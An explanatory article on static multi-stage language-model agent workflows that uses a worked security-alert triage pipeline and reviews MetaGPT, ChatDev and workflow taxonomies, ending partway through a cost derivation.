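# Static multi-stage workflows of language-model agents: how they work and where they fail

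## Language-model agents and staged pipelines

A static multi-stage workflow is a computer program that takes a task through several stages in a set order, with language models doing the work at most of them. Language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they take in text and produce text. The designer decides beforehand on the stages, the job of each one and what passes between them, and the program puts every input through that same structure. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the program generates queries, retrieves outside information, validates it and summarises it. A security team could use this sequence to investigate alerts, which are warnings from monitoring software about possible break-ins.

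### A model call and the agent loop

The smallest unit in these systems is the model call, in which a program sends the model text, called the prompt, and gets text back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a word or part of one. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token corresponds to about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word.

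Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in a single call, including both prompt and answer. The four newest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* all have a window of a million tokens. Anthropic estimates that this holds about 555,000 words or 2.5 million characters under its current way of splitting text into tokens, which is less than OpenAI's rule would suggest. That is roughly the length of *War and Peace*, but only 12,500 lines of a server log at 200 characters a line, which a busy server can write very quickly. It is also unwise to fill the window just because there is room. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, which developers call "context rot", though the guide gives no figure for how fast.

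A model needs tools to look anything up. A tool is an ordinary piece of software, such as a log search or a command line, which the program describes to the model in the prompt. The model can then output a request to use the tool with particular settings. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeated cycle is the agent loop. In Codex, the loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls may come first. The sequence of calls isn't fixed in advance, because the model's output after each result determines whether the program runs another tool and which one.

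The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must resend the whole history each time, and the prompt gets longer with every step. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Designers also commonly cap the number of rounds, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a developer guide first published in December 2024.

### From one call to several agents

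If the designer already knows the steps, no model needs to work them out, and the program can make its calls in a set order, feeding each answer into the next prompt. Anthropic calls this prompt chaining. One of its examples is to write an outline, check that it meets certain criteria, and then write the document from it. The check is a gate, and ordinary code can often do it, for example by confirming that all the required headings are there. Chaining is meant to improve accuracy by making each call an easier task, but the user waits longer.

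A chain of language-model calls becomes a multi-agent system when the calls have different jobs. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a workflow with three language-model components: an Investigator, a Summary component and an Incident Verdict component. They explain in a footnote that these are simply new calls with different prompts. All three use the same model in any one run.

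Agents differ mostly in what goes into the model call. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workflow design, describes a model step by its instruction, its context, its tools, and the model with its text-generation settings. A designer can vary any of these. Input to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 per million tokens, while input to Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8, so it makes sense to use the cheaper model for sorting and the more expensive one for hard judgements. Tools can also differ between agents. *CORTEX* (Wei, 2025) splits the investigation of alerts between an agent that inspects sequences of activity, several that query external systems, and one that reasons from their findings to a decision.

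Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools, and uses "workflow" for models and tools that run along predefined code paths. By that definition the three components above are not agents, and Eilertsen and colleagues say that the components fall short of "proper AI agents". Yue and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any model step that has its own prompt, tools or model within a multi-agent system. Only the loose sense fits pipelines, where an agent is a language model with instructions, context and usually tools, which a program calls to do a job.

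Who picks the next step matters more than the label. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a range. At one end, a single agent with tools picks every step. At the other, code determines everything and no language model is involved. In between are workflows in which a developer-defined graph controls the process and agents handle the steps that need reasoning. Static multi-stage workflows belong in this middle region. An agent inside one may have a lot of freedom over, say, which words to search for, and its output may even select a branch. For example, the Incident Verdict component can send a case back for more evidence, but the designer coded that branch in advance, and the code allows only two passes.

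Security teams have long worked from playbooks, which are written procedures for responding to a given type of incident. They also divide the work between first-tier analysts, who close alerts or pass them on, and higher tiers, who investigate further. A staged pipeline applies the same two ideas to language models, with the procedure written as program code and the job descriptions as prompts.

### One alert through four stages

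The first-tier job is called triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are real compromises. Many alerts come from rules that correctly match a suspicious pattern in legitimate activity. The analyst either closes the alert or escalates it for further investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but closing a real one can be much worse, because it may get no further review while the attack continues.

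The alert itself rarely settles the matter. The evidence is in the logs, the records that servers and network devices keep of what they do, and someone or something has to search them. One option is an agent loop. Tsegai and colleagues tested several designs, among them one that could make up to five tool calls per alert, with each result guiding the next action. The other option is a pipeline with four stages:

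1. Write search queries from the alert.
2. Retrieve logs and advisories. An advisory is a notice about a flaw in a product and the versions it affects.
3. Validate the evidence.
4. Summarise it for a human analyst.

The alert below is invented but ordinary. Scans for known weaknesses in WordPress, the website software, account for 94 of the 225 attack alerts in the test set of Tsegai and colleagues. Much of the example workflow comes from that of Eilertsen and colleagues, which searched logs but not advisories and ended with its own verdict.

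At 14:02 a detector raises an alert about web-03, the server behind a company's public website. An outside address, 203.0.113.40, has sent it 40 malformed requests in one minute, all to the upload page of a contact-form plugin.

**Stage 1: queries.** The input is the text of the alert and a description of the searches on offer. An agent turns this into four searches. It wants all requests from that address to web-03 between 13:37 and 14:07, all logins and new files on web-03 in the same half hour, the version of the plugin on web-03 according to the company's inventory, and any advisory about the plugin. The output has a strict format so that code can read it. The first search might look like this:

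`SELECT time, path, status FROM web_log WHERE host = 'web-03' AND source = '203.0.113.40' AND time BETWEEN '13:37' AND '14:07' LIMIT 100`

Eilertsen and colleagues used a half-hour window, from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after. Their Investigator could pick up to four ready-made queries and write one of its own, and it always had to include a keyword search of the unstructured logs.

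**Stage 2: retrieval.** The input is the four searches. Code runs them, so this stage needs no model. The code should also reject some queries. In the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, a query that the model wrote itself had to be a single SELECT statement, which reads data without changing it, and the code limited the period and the number of rows. For web-03, the output is a bundle of records. They show 40 requests, each of which the server answered with an error, and no logins or new files. The inventory lists version 4.3 of the plugin. The search for advisories returns one, for a flaw in versions before 4.2 that lets an outsider upload a program to the server without a password.

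A pipeline or a single agent has to select the evidence, because giving a model all the logs would be expensive and they might not fit in its context window. Filling the context window of Claude Fable 5.2 once costs about $8 in input, so doing this for each of 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $80,000 daily.

**Stage 3: validation.** A second agent, with different instructions, receives the alert and the bundle. It checks that the records concern the right server, address and half hour, that the advisory is about the same plugin, and that version 4.3 is outside the affected range. It outputs a short note on each item and one field with the value "pass". Code reads that field and starts stage 4. If the field had any other value, the code would follow whatever branch the designer had written, such as another round of searches.

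**Stage 4: summary.** The input is the validated evidence and the notes. A third agent writes the output, which is what the analyst reads:

> An outside address sent 40 malformed requests to the contact-form plugin on web-03 within one minute. All of them failed. The known upload flaw affects versions before 4.2, and the inventory lists 4.3. The logs show no logins or new files between 13:37 and 14:07. The suggested action is to block the address and close the alert.

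The analyst agrees and closes it.

The models chose the searches, judged the evidence and wrote the summary, but they did not choose the order of the work. Given the same alert, a single agent in a loop might have looked up the plugin version first and stopped as soon as it found 4.3. That would have been quicker and, in this case, would have reached the same answer, but it would not have shown whether the attacker had got in some other way. The pipeline ran the search for logins and new files because stage 1 put it on the list, and the inventory result could not cancel it.

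### Two claims about such pipelines

Li and Zhu, writing in December 2025, argue both for and against this design. In its favour, they say that decomposition, or splitting the task into specialised stages, improves modularity, interpretability and task performance compared with single-agent workflows. Modularity means that a team can change one part without rebuilding the rest. If the company finds a better source of advisories, it should only have to change stage 2. Interpretability means that people can follow how the system got to its answer, here by reading what passed from stage to stage. Performance is a separate matter, since a pipeline could be easy to maintain and still produce worse summaries than one capable agent. Whether a pipeline performs better also depends a good deal on which single agent it is compared with. The simplest workflow that Li and Zhu describe is close to a chatbot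 with some tools attached, which is much easier to beat than an agent that can keep searching until it has what it needs.

Li and Zhu trace the weaknesses of static workflows to the same fixed structure. The order and the roles do not change in response to surprises or manipulation, so when an early assumption turns out to be false, only a human can correct the course. They conclude that static workflows remain effective for predictable tasks but struggle where "uncertainty, deception, and adaptation are intrinsic", and their first example is cybersecurity. In the web-03 case, the summary depends on an accurate inventory. If someone rolled the plugin back to version 4.1 last week without recording it, every stage can do its job correctly and the analyst will still close an alert about a vulnerable server. An attacker who knew that the searches stop five minutes after the alert could also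 come back at 14:10, after the search window has closed.

The passage neither reports nor cites measurements for either claim, so both need evidence from elsewhere. Both could easily be true. A pipeline might do better than a single agent on most alerts and still fail badly on the few where an assumption is wrong or an attacker has studied the procedure. An average score over ordinary alerts would then support the first claim but provide very little evidence about the second. This matters for alert triage because the steps are highly routine, but some of the people behind the traffic want the alert closed.

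## What is fixed in a static workflow

Both of Li and Zhu's claims depend on what counts as fixed. Much of what the pipeline in the web-03 example does varies from run to run, because it writes different searches for every alert and may go back for more evidence. Yue and colleagues separate what varies from what doesn't most exactly, by distinguishing the reusable design of a workflow, the part of that design that one run uses, and the record of what happened during the run.

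### Template, realized graph and trace

Yue and colleagues treat a workflow as a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows. The reusable design is the template, and it has five parts:

*G* = (*V*, *E*, Φ, Σ, *A*)

*V* is the set of nodes, which here are the stages, and *E* is the set of arrows between them. Φ contains each node's settings, such as its prompt, tools and model. Σ is the scheduling policy, which determines which node runs next and when the run ends. *A* is the set of changes the system may make to the graph in use, such as switching on an optional node or adding a new one.

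For the alert pipeline, with one possible return path filled in, the template could look like this:

- *V* = {queries, retrieval, validation, summary}.
- *E* = {queries → retrieval, retrieval → validation, validation → summary, validation → queries}. The last arrow is the return path for a case that needs more evidence.
- Φ gives the queries stage a prompt, a description of the searches on offer, an output format and a model. Retrieval has no model, so its settings are database connections and limits, such as SELECT statements only and at most 100 rows. Validation and summary each have their own prompt and model.
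- Σ runs queries, retrieval and validation in that order and then reads the field that validation outputs. On "pass", it runs summary and stops. On anything else, it goes back to queries, but only once. After a second failure it runs summary anyway, with a note that the evidence is incomplete.
- *A* is empty, so nothing can add, remove or reconnect a stage during a run.

Anyone with this template can list both possible routes before the first alert arrives. One takes four steps, and the other includes a second round of searches and takes seven.

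The realized graph is the structure that a particular run uses. The web-03 evidence passed validation the first time, so that run's realized graph has all four nodes but only three of the four arrows. An alert that needed a second round would use all four arrows. A static workflow can thus have different realized graphs for different inputs. Yue and colleagues call a workflow dynamic only if the system chooses or revises some of the structure at run time, beyond what the template specifies.

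The trace is the record of the run. Formally it is a sequence of entries (*s*, *a*, *o*, *c*), one for each step, which give the state of the system, the action, the resulting observation and the cost. For web-03 it might read as follows, with token counts as invented as the alert:

| Step | State | Action | Observation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert received | Call the query agent | Four searches | 1,500 tokens |
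| 2 | Searches ready | Run the searches | 40 failed requests, no logins or new files, version 4.3, one advisory | 4 database calls |
| 3 | Evidence collected | Call the validation agent | A note on each item and "pass" | 5,000 tokens |
| 4 | Evidence passed | Call the summary agent | Summary for the analyst | 5,500 tokens |

Two runs with the same realized graph can have different traces, for instance because the query agent worded a search differently or a database timed out. Distinguishing the graph from the trace helps locate a fault. If a search returned nothing because the agent misspelt the server's name, the mistake will be in the trace. But if no available search can read the plugin version from the server itself, which would reveal an unrecorded rollback, the fault is in the template and will be present in every run. Yue and colleagues suggest reading traces before rewriting prompts,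 because a better prompt is unlikely to help if the workflow lacks a necessary node.

### When the structure is decided, and how far it can change

In this scheme, a workflow is static if its structure is fixed before deployment. The structure can still include conditional steps, loops and random choices, as long as they are written into it in advance. Many systems fall between static and dynamic, so Yue and colleagues add two descriptors.

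Graph determination time is when the structure is decided, which can be offline, before execution (once the input is known), or during execution. Graph plasticity mode is how far the structure can change at that point. The options are none, select (use part of a larger fixed graph), generate (build a new graph for the run) and edit (change the graph while it runs).

The alert pipeline is classed as "offline" and "none" because its stages are set in advance and stay the same for every alert. If a controller rated each alert for difficulty and skipped validation for the easy ones, that would be selection before execution. If a model drew up a new list of stages for each alert, including malware analysis only when there was a file to analyse, that would be generation before execution. If the system found an unexpected login halfway through and created a new agent to examine that account, that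 would be editing during execution.

### Anthropic's five workflow patterns

Anthropic instead distinguishes workflows from agents by whether predefined code or the model is in control. Classifying systems by when their structure was settled usually gives the same result, but not always.

Anthropic lists five workflow patterns. The first is prompt chaining, which the alert pipeline mostly follows. In routing, a model or an ordinary classifier sorts the input and sends it to a specialised follow-up, because a prompt tuned for one kind of input can do worse on others. Web scans could get one set of prompts and suspicious logins another. Parallelization runs several calls side by side, either on separate parts of the task or on the same task several times. For example, three validation agents could vote on whether the evidence holds up. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a response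 and another criticises it, in a loop. The return path from validation to queries is a simple version of this. A designer can write these four patterns into a template in advance.

In the remaining pattern, orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks the task into subtasks, hands them to worker models and combines the results. Anthropic recommends it for tasks whose subtasks the designer can't predict, and distinguishes it from parallelization because the orchestrator determines the subtasks from the specific input. Anthropic counts this pattern as a workflow, but it is normally dynamic by Yue and colleagues' definition, since part of the graph doesn't exist until the orchestrator has seen the input. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a second survey, by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), also separates it from fixed workflows. It divides workflows into fixed, automated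 and evolving ones, and puts those with an orchestrator under "automated".

Anthropic's usage still makes some sense, because predefined code calls the orchestrator, passes each item on the resulting list to a worker, and collects the answers. Only the list is new each time, and how much that matters depends on what it can contain. The queries stage of the alert pipeline also produces a list, and code runs each search on it. It would be odd to call the pipeline dynamic for that reason, because a search is just input to a stage that the designer has already defined and limited. But if the list could contain "an agent with access to staff mailboxes", the model would be deciding on roles, tools and authority.

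A reasonable test is whether the list decides which kinds of agent take part and what they may do. If it only supplies work for an existing role, it is data. By this test, a system that gives each log file to its own copy of the same worker is static, even though the number of workers varies. Yue and colleagues might disagree in some cases, since they count spawning an agent in response to feedback as a dynamic change.

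### Li and Zhu's four types

Li and Zhu sort workflows by how they organise intelligence, control and feedback. The simplest type is the enhanced chatbot, which has no persistent memory, so the prompt has to supply the context again at each interaction. The second is the static multi-stage workflow, and the third is the "decentralized sequential" workflow. The fourth is the dynamic closed-loop workflow, in which the order of work emerges from how agents, tools, memory and environment interact, and agents can revise plans or switch roles.

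Li and Zhu's decentralized sequential workflow is hard to distinguish from their static workflow. In the decentralized type, several agents work in stages, each reasoning about its own subtask, using its own tools and passing its result to the next. Li and Zhu contrast this with central orchestration and say that authority is spread across the agents. But their static type also consists of agents or similar components that do specialised jobs and pass output downstream, and they describe both types as modular. They don't say whether the order of the agents in the decentralized type is set in advance.

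If the order is set in advance, the two types have the same nodes, arrows and order. In the web-03 pipeline, for example, the query agent could run its own searches and send the results straight to the validation agent, with no central program in between. There may be good engineering reasons to do this, and Li and Zhu mention scalability and fault isolation, but every alert would still take one of the same routes. If the order isn't set in advance and agents can hand over to any other agent they choose, the workflow is dynamic, so neither reading gives a third kind of structure.

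Li and Zhu also match their types to game theory, but this doesn't supply the missing difference between static and sequential workflows. They pair static workflows with one-shot or simultaneous-move games, where agents act without observing the consequences downstream. They pair sequential workflows with Stackelberg games, where a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. Any pipeline is sequential in that sense. In both types, the validation agent sees the evidence before it acts, and the query agent doesn't see what happens later. An early agent could perhaps anticipate how a later one will respond, but a designer can arrange that by adding a sentence to the prompt ("the validation agent rejects records without a timestamp") without changing the workflow's structure.

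A more important difference is between Li and Zhu's idea of "static" and the one that Yue and colleagues use. Li and Zhu write that agents in a static workflow can't skip stages or revisit earlier decisions dynamically, and they leave any correction to a human. This is true of a straight line of stages, but not quite true of the alert pipeline, which is static by Yue and colleagues' definition and can still recover from a bad first set of searches without human help. A static workflow can therefore correct itself, but only in the ways that the designer wrote in beforehand. The alert pipeline still couldn't correct for the unrecorded plugin rollback, because a second round of searches would read the same wrong inventory.

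### Hard cases

A static workflow can include branches and loops. Yue and colleagues count the rule "if retrieval fails, retry once" as a static branch because its logic is in the template. A loop with a stopping rule is also static, whether the rule is a maximum number of rounds or a model's judgement that the work is good enough. Li and colleagues also include branches, local loops and prespecified retries in their fixed workflows.

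A loop with no stopping rule is also fixed in a static workflow. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that cost $47,000 before anyone noticed, when it should have cost less than $50. The workflow had three steps, research, analyse and verify. The designer had connected "verify" only back to "analyse", so the two agents called each other indefinitely. Each step looked fine by itself, and the graph passed the framework's own checks.

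Routers are harder to classify, because routing and pruning do nearly the same thing. A router picks one of several branches that the designer wrote, which is conditional execution and therefore static. A pruning method starts from a large fixed graph and removes agents or connections to suit each query, which Yue and colleagues call dynamic. In both cases, the input decides which part of a fixed graph runs. Yue and colleagues don't seem entirely consistent about this. They describe QualityFlow, a system for writing programs, as largely fixed, with a quality checker that decides whether to submit the program, clarify the task, revert or continue. They classify it as editing during execution, but if the designer wrote all of those options in advance, it looks like a static workflow with a router.

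The clear cases of static and dynamic workflows differ mostly in the number of possibilities. A router with five branches has five routes, and the designer can test each one. Ten agents that can all talk to each other have 45 connections, and a method that can keep or drop each connection can produce about 35 trillion graphs. A designer can examine only a tiny fraction of these. It seems right to call the second case dynamic, although dropping connections can never add a stage that the full graph lacks.

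A workflow can be static even if one of its stages is an agent that chooses its own actions. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which a designer first specifies the inputs and outputs of each step and then chooses how to carry it out, with options such as ordinary code, a single model call, an agent loop with tools, or a model that writes and runs new code for the input at hand. The designer can change how one step is carried out without changing the others. The designer also chooses how to implement the top level of the system. The workflow is static if the top level is a fixed Python function, and dynamic if it is an agent loop that calls the same tools.

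What counts as fixed therefore depends on the level at which one draws the graph. If the validation stage were an agent with a dozen tools, the four stages would stay fixed while the steps inside validation varied. Any agent loop can be drawn as a static workflow with one stage, so the term "static" is informative only when the fixed stages divide up a good part of the work. Li and colleagues come close to the one-stage case when they list SWE-agent as a fixed workflow, although it is a programming agent whose model chooses each command.

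A human who can intervene may be inside the template or outside it. Chen and colleagues count human checkpoints as a type of node, along with agents, tools and routers. If the alert pipeline stopped for an analyst to approve the searches, it would have a fifth node and still be static. An analyst who doubts the summary and logs in to web-03 to look at the plugin is outside the template. If the analyst could add a stage during a run, the structure of that run would no longer be fixed, even though no model had changed it.

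The last case is a workflow that a model wrote. In the dynamic workflows feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a script that coordinates many agents for the task a user describes. The user can read the script and run it again, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. The first run is dynamic because the model generated the structure for that task. If a security team then saves the script and uses it unchanged on every new alert, it becomes a static template, provided the script doesn't let a model decide on new roles during a run. Kumar and colleagues deliberately use a model to produce a fixed workflow. They have it write several candidate Python workflows, test them on training examples, use the failures to guide another round, and keep the best. The chosen workflow may decline an input it can't handle. The system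 then falls back on a single model call, which the designers also set up in advance.

A workflow is static if its structure was settled before the input arrived, regardless of who wrote the template or how much searching it took to find. The literature doesn't always label workflows this way. For example, AFlow is a program that tries many workflow designs and keeps the one that scores best. Yue and colleagues classify it as static because the chosen design stays the same once it is in use, while Li and colleagues classify it as "evolving".

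### Fixed structure and variable results

A workflow with a fixed structure can still produce different outputs, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues describe a workflow as a deterministic control structure that joins nondeterministic agents. The route through the workflow can also vary. Given the web-03 alert twice, the validation agent might pass the evidence once and ask for more the second time. A designer can also build in randomness, say by sending one alert in twenty to a second validator, and the workflow stays static because the odds are set in the template. A program that built a different graph for every alert would be dynamic, even if it followed strict rules and used no randomness.

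Predictability comes partly from fixed structure. Anthropic says workflows offer predictability and consistency for well-defined tasks. Kumar and colleagues write that the flexibility of an agent loop makes its cost and performance unpredictable. The alert pipeline makes at most five model calls per alert, because queries and validation can each run twice and summary once. But this limit comes from the cap on the return path, as the $47,000 loop shows.

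A designer cannot fully predict a workflow's behaviour from its graph alone. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from users of 13 frameworks and identified 783 bugs in how workflows were put together. Only about a quarter were visible in the pattern of nodes and arrows. The rest depended on how particular steps behave, for instance when two agents write to the same place at the same time and one result silently replaces the other. However, software can inspect a fixed design before it runs. Chen and colleagues' analyser, which also considers how steps behave, found 84% of the bugs in a test set of 135 faulty workflows, and 91% of its warnings were correct, while the frameworks' built-in checks found none of the bugs.

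A workflow can be static however capable its agents are. When Li and Zhu describe static workflows as "structure without true autonomy", they mean that agents can't change the workflow. Replacing the model in the validation stage with a stronger one changes only Φ. Training the models further doesn't make the workflow dynamic either. Yue and colleagues count Optima, which trains models on records of their own collaboration, as static as long as the arrangement of agents stays the same. A stronger validation agent might well notice that the inventory entry for web-03 is suspiciously old. It could say so in its note or ask for another round of searches, but it couldn't log in to the server and check unless the designer had given it a tool for that.

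## Roles, handoffs and modularity

An agent's role consists of the instructions, tools and information the designer gives it for its stage, and the decisions it may make. The alert pipeline has three agents with different roles, although one model could be used for all three. Much of the early research on dividing work this way came from pipelines that write software, and MetaGPT is one of the best known.

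### MetaGPT and ChatDev

Human software teams often follow standard operating procedures, which set out who does what and what each person hands over. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, turned a procedure of this kind into a sequence of prompts. A user types a request, for example for a small game, and five agents work on it in turn:

| Role | Waits for | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | A requirements document, which lists what the software must do and what its users want from it |
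| Architect | The requirements document | A system design, with a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between parts, and a diagram of which part calls which |
| Project Manager | The system design | A list of tasks |
| Engineer | The list of tasks | Code |
| QA Engineer | The code | Tests of the code |

Each agent has a profile with a name, a goal and constraints. Some also have their own tools. For example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code.

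Each agent publishes its work to a shared message board instead of sending it directly to other agents, and subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The Architect mainly follows the requirements document and can ignore what the QA Engineer writes. An agent starts work only when everything it depends on is on the board. In Yue and colleagues' terms, the subscriptions are the arrows of the graph. The designer sets them in advance, so the order of work is as fixed as in the alert pipeline, even though the program doesn't have to list the stages in order. The board also gives agents access to much earlier documents, so the Engineer can check the original requirements instead of relying on the Architect's version, which should reduce the information lost at handoffs.

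In the first versions, agents reviewed code only by reading it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added a loop in which the Engineer writes and runs tests for its own code. If a test fails, the Engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and its earlier attempts, and then changes the code. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries, so it is static and capped, like the return path in the alert pipeline.

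*ChatDev* (2023) presents another simulated software company, which goes through design, coding and testing in that order. It divides each phase into subtasks, and an instructor agent and an assistant agent work out a solution to each one in conversation. To reduce made-up content, the assistant can ask for details before it answers. A later variant, *UA-ChatDev* (2026), has five subtasks and allows up to ten rounds of conversation in each. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), both MetaGPT and ChatDev "hard-wire a particular organization structure", so they differ mainly in how their agents hand off work.

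Hong and colleagues preferred documents because free conversation can distort a message over several rounds, and because agents playing roles sometimes make small talk. A document with required sections is also easier for code to check. But an agent that receives a document can't ask its author for missing details, whereas ChatDev's assistant can ask for them.

### MetaGPT's results in 2023 and 2026

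With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 87.7% of MBPP, a set of 427 Python tasks. The test loop contributed 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points to these scores. Hong and colleagues also wrote 70 larger tasks and compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven of them. On a scale from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), MetaGPT's programs scored 3.75 and ChatDev's 2.25. MetaGPT still scored 3.67 without the test loop, so running the code doesn't explain most of the gap. People had to correct MetaGPT's code an average of 0.83 times per project, compared with 2.5 times for ChatDev's. MetaGPT used 31,255 tokens per project and ChatDev 19,292. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and Hong and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves.

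MetaGPT is now used mostly as a baseline for newer systems. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) ran it with GPT-4.1 mini in *MA-Mesh* and found that it did about as well as a single agent that reasons step by step. MetaGPT completed 70.5% of tasks that required a program with a graphical interface, against 66.0% for the single agent, but only 42.1% of web development tasks, against 45.7%. The first gap is only slightly larger than the spread of MetaGPT's own scores between runs, and the second is well within it. When Lee and colleagues made agents stop at random, MetaGPT fell to 7.4% and 4.8%, and the single agent fell to zero. MetaGPT's drop is unsurprising because each stage depends on the one before and the template has no substitute for a missing agent.

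A second comparison looks much worse for MetaGPT but is harder to interpret. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents three tasks: analysing a dataset, debugging a program and extending a code library. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. MetaGPT averaged 33.9%, while a team that could revise its task list as it worked averaged 79.7%. However, the researchers ran MetaGPT's original 2023 code and note that it put files where the Architect's design placed them, which wasn't always where the task required them.

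The library task suggests that this mattered a lot. All the required functions were known in advance, so a fixed plan should have been enough, and a team whose plan was frozen at the start scored 40%, the same as the team that could revise its plan. MetaGPT scored 6%, and its fixed order of work can't fully explain that score, because the frozen plan was fixed too.

### Which part of a role does the work

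The validation agent in the alert pipeline has instructions to check each record and has no tools. It receives the alert and the evidence but not the query agent's reasoning. It can request one more round of searches but cannot close the alert. A designer could change the agent's instructions, tools, inputs or authority without changing the other three.

In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the general case for specialised roles, arguing that as tasks get larger, it becomes hard to give one agent all the necessary abilities without conflicts over its prompt, context and objectives. This is plausible, since an agent that has just written four searches has an obvious conflict if it also has to judge whether they were good enough. But the argument doesn't establish whether separate prompts, contexts or objectives help most.

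Experiments that remove a whole role don't show why the role helped, because they change several things at once. Hong and colleagues tried MetaGPT with fewer roles on two tasks. The Engineer alone produced programs that didn't work, with a score of 1.0 and ten human corrections. Adding the Product Manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding the Architect and Project Manager as well raised it to 4.0, with 2.5 corrections. The cost rose from $0.92 with the Engineer alone to $1.39 with all four roles. But removing the Architect removes a prompt, a design document and some computation, and any of these could explain the lower score.

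*PublicAgent* (2025) reports a similar test of a pipeline that answers questions from public data. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline beat a version without the data-finding agent on 83.7% of queries when judged for completeness, but beat a version without the report-writing agent on only 53.1% when judged for factual accuracy. This makes sense if information matters more than assigned roles, since later stages can't analyse data that no agent found, whereas a strong model can probably write a report without a separate agent for it.

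Some direct evidence suggests that role titles do little. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) examines the internals of medical models prompted with roles such as medical student, and finds that the prompts mostly changed the models' language style, not their reasoning. Telling the validation agent that it is "a senior analyst with twenty years' experience" may therefore change little beyond its tone. An instruction such as "reject any record from outside the half hour" is different because it adds a rule the model would not otherwise know.

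*Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) reports that removing outside tools lowered the results of both frameworks tested, while removing explicit control over which agent went next made little difference as long as the prompts described each agent's job clearly. However, *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) reports that models often reasoned significantly better without tools and their descriptions in the prompt. This is a reason to give each role only the tools it needs, an advantage that a single agent doing every job can't easily have.

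The parts of an agent's role that code can enforce are what it can see and what it is allowed to do. *EnRealWorld* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that build simulated physical worlds. A Manager writes the specification, an Engineer builds the world and a Researcher tests it. During building, the other two can't see the Engineer's unfinished work or the results of the Engineer's own tests. The Researcher plans its tests from the user's original request, so they won't automatically repeat the Engineer's mistake if it has misread that request. When the Engineer finishes, the program freezes a copy of the world for the Researcher, which can test it but can't repair it. The Engineer can read the accepted specification but can't edit it, so it can't make a failing world pass by lowering the standard.

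This only requires the program to withhold certain text and refuse certain actions, which a prompt alone can't guarantee. The Researcher doesn't need to know more than the Engineer. The alert pipeline also withholds text, on a small scale, when it gives the validation agent the evidence but not the query agent's reasons for expecting it.

### One conversation in place of several agents

If the agents in a workflow share a model and can all see the same text, the reason for keeping them separate isn't obvious. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) proves that one conversation can reproduce such a workflow under certain conditions.

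Suppose every agent uses the same model *b*. At step *t*, the workflow picks an agent on the basis of the history so far, *h*. The model receives that agent's prompt *p* together with the history, and produces a message *m* with probability *b*(*m* | *p*, *h*). The message and any tool result are then added to the history, and the workflow picks the next agent. Now replace the separate agents with a single conversation. At each step the program gives the model the prompt for the next role, along with everything that has happened so far. Xu and colleagues' proposition is that both versions produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, provided that:

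- the tools have the same effects whenever they get the same inputs
- the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs
- the model generates text deterministically, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. At the first step, both versions send the same text to the same model, so any given answer is equally likely in both. The same is true at every later step, because if the histories match so far, the model again receives the same text.

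The result is close to true by definition, because the set-up gives every agent the whole history. Real workflows often give an agent only part of it. In a single conversation, the validation agent's turn would come after the query agent's full output, including anything the query agent wrote about what it expected to find. The model would then be answering a different prompt, and the proposition would no longer apply. A single conversation can reproduce a role's instructions, and code can change the available tools and permissions at every turn. But it can't withhold information from a later role unless the program deletes earlier text, in which case it is not really one conversation.

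The "single agent" in Xu and colleagues' version still goes through every stage of a static workflow, with code setting the order of the roles and supplying each prompt. The proposition therefore doesn't show that an agent choosing its own steps in a loop would do as well as a pipeline.

#### The cost argument

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values. Software can store these in a KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again when the text continues. Let *L*ₜ be the length of the prompt at step *t*, Δ*L*ₜ the number of tokens added since the previous step, and *g*ₜ the cost of generating the answer. Then the costs are proportional to:

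Separate agents: Σ (*L*ₜ + *g*ₜ)

One conversation: Σ (Δ*L*ₜ + *g*ₜ)

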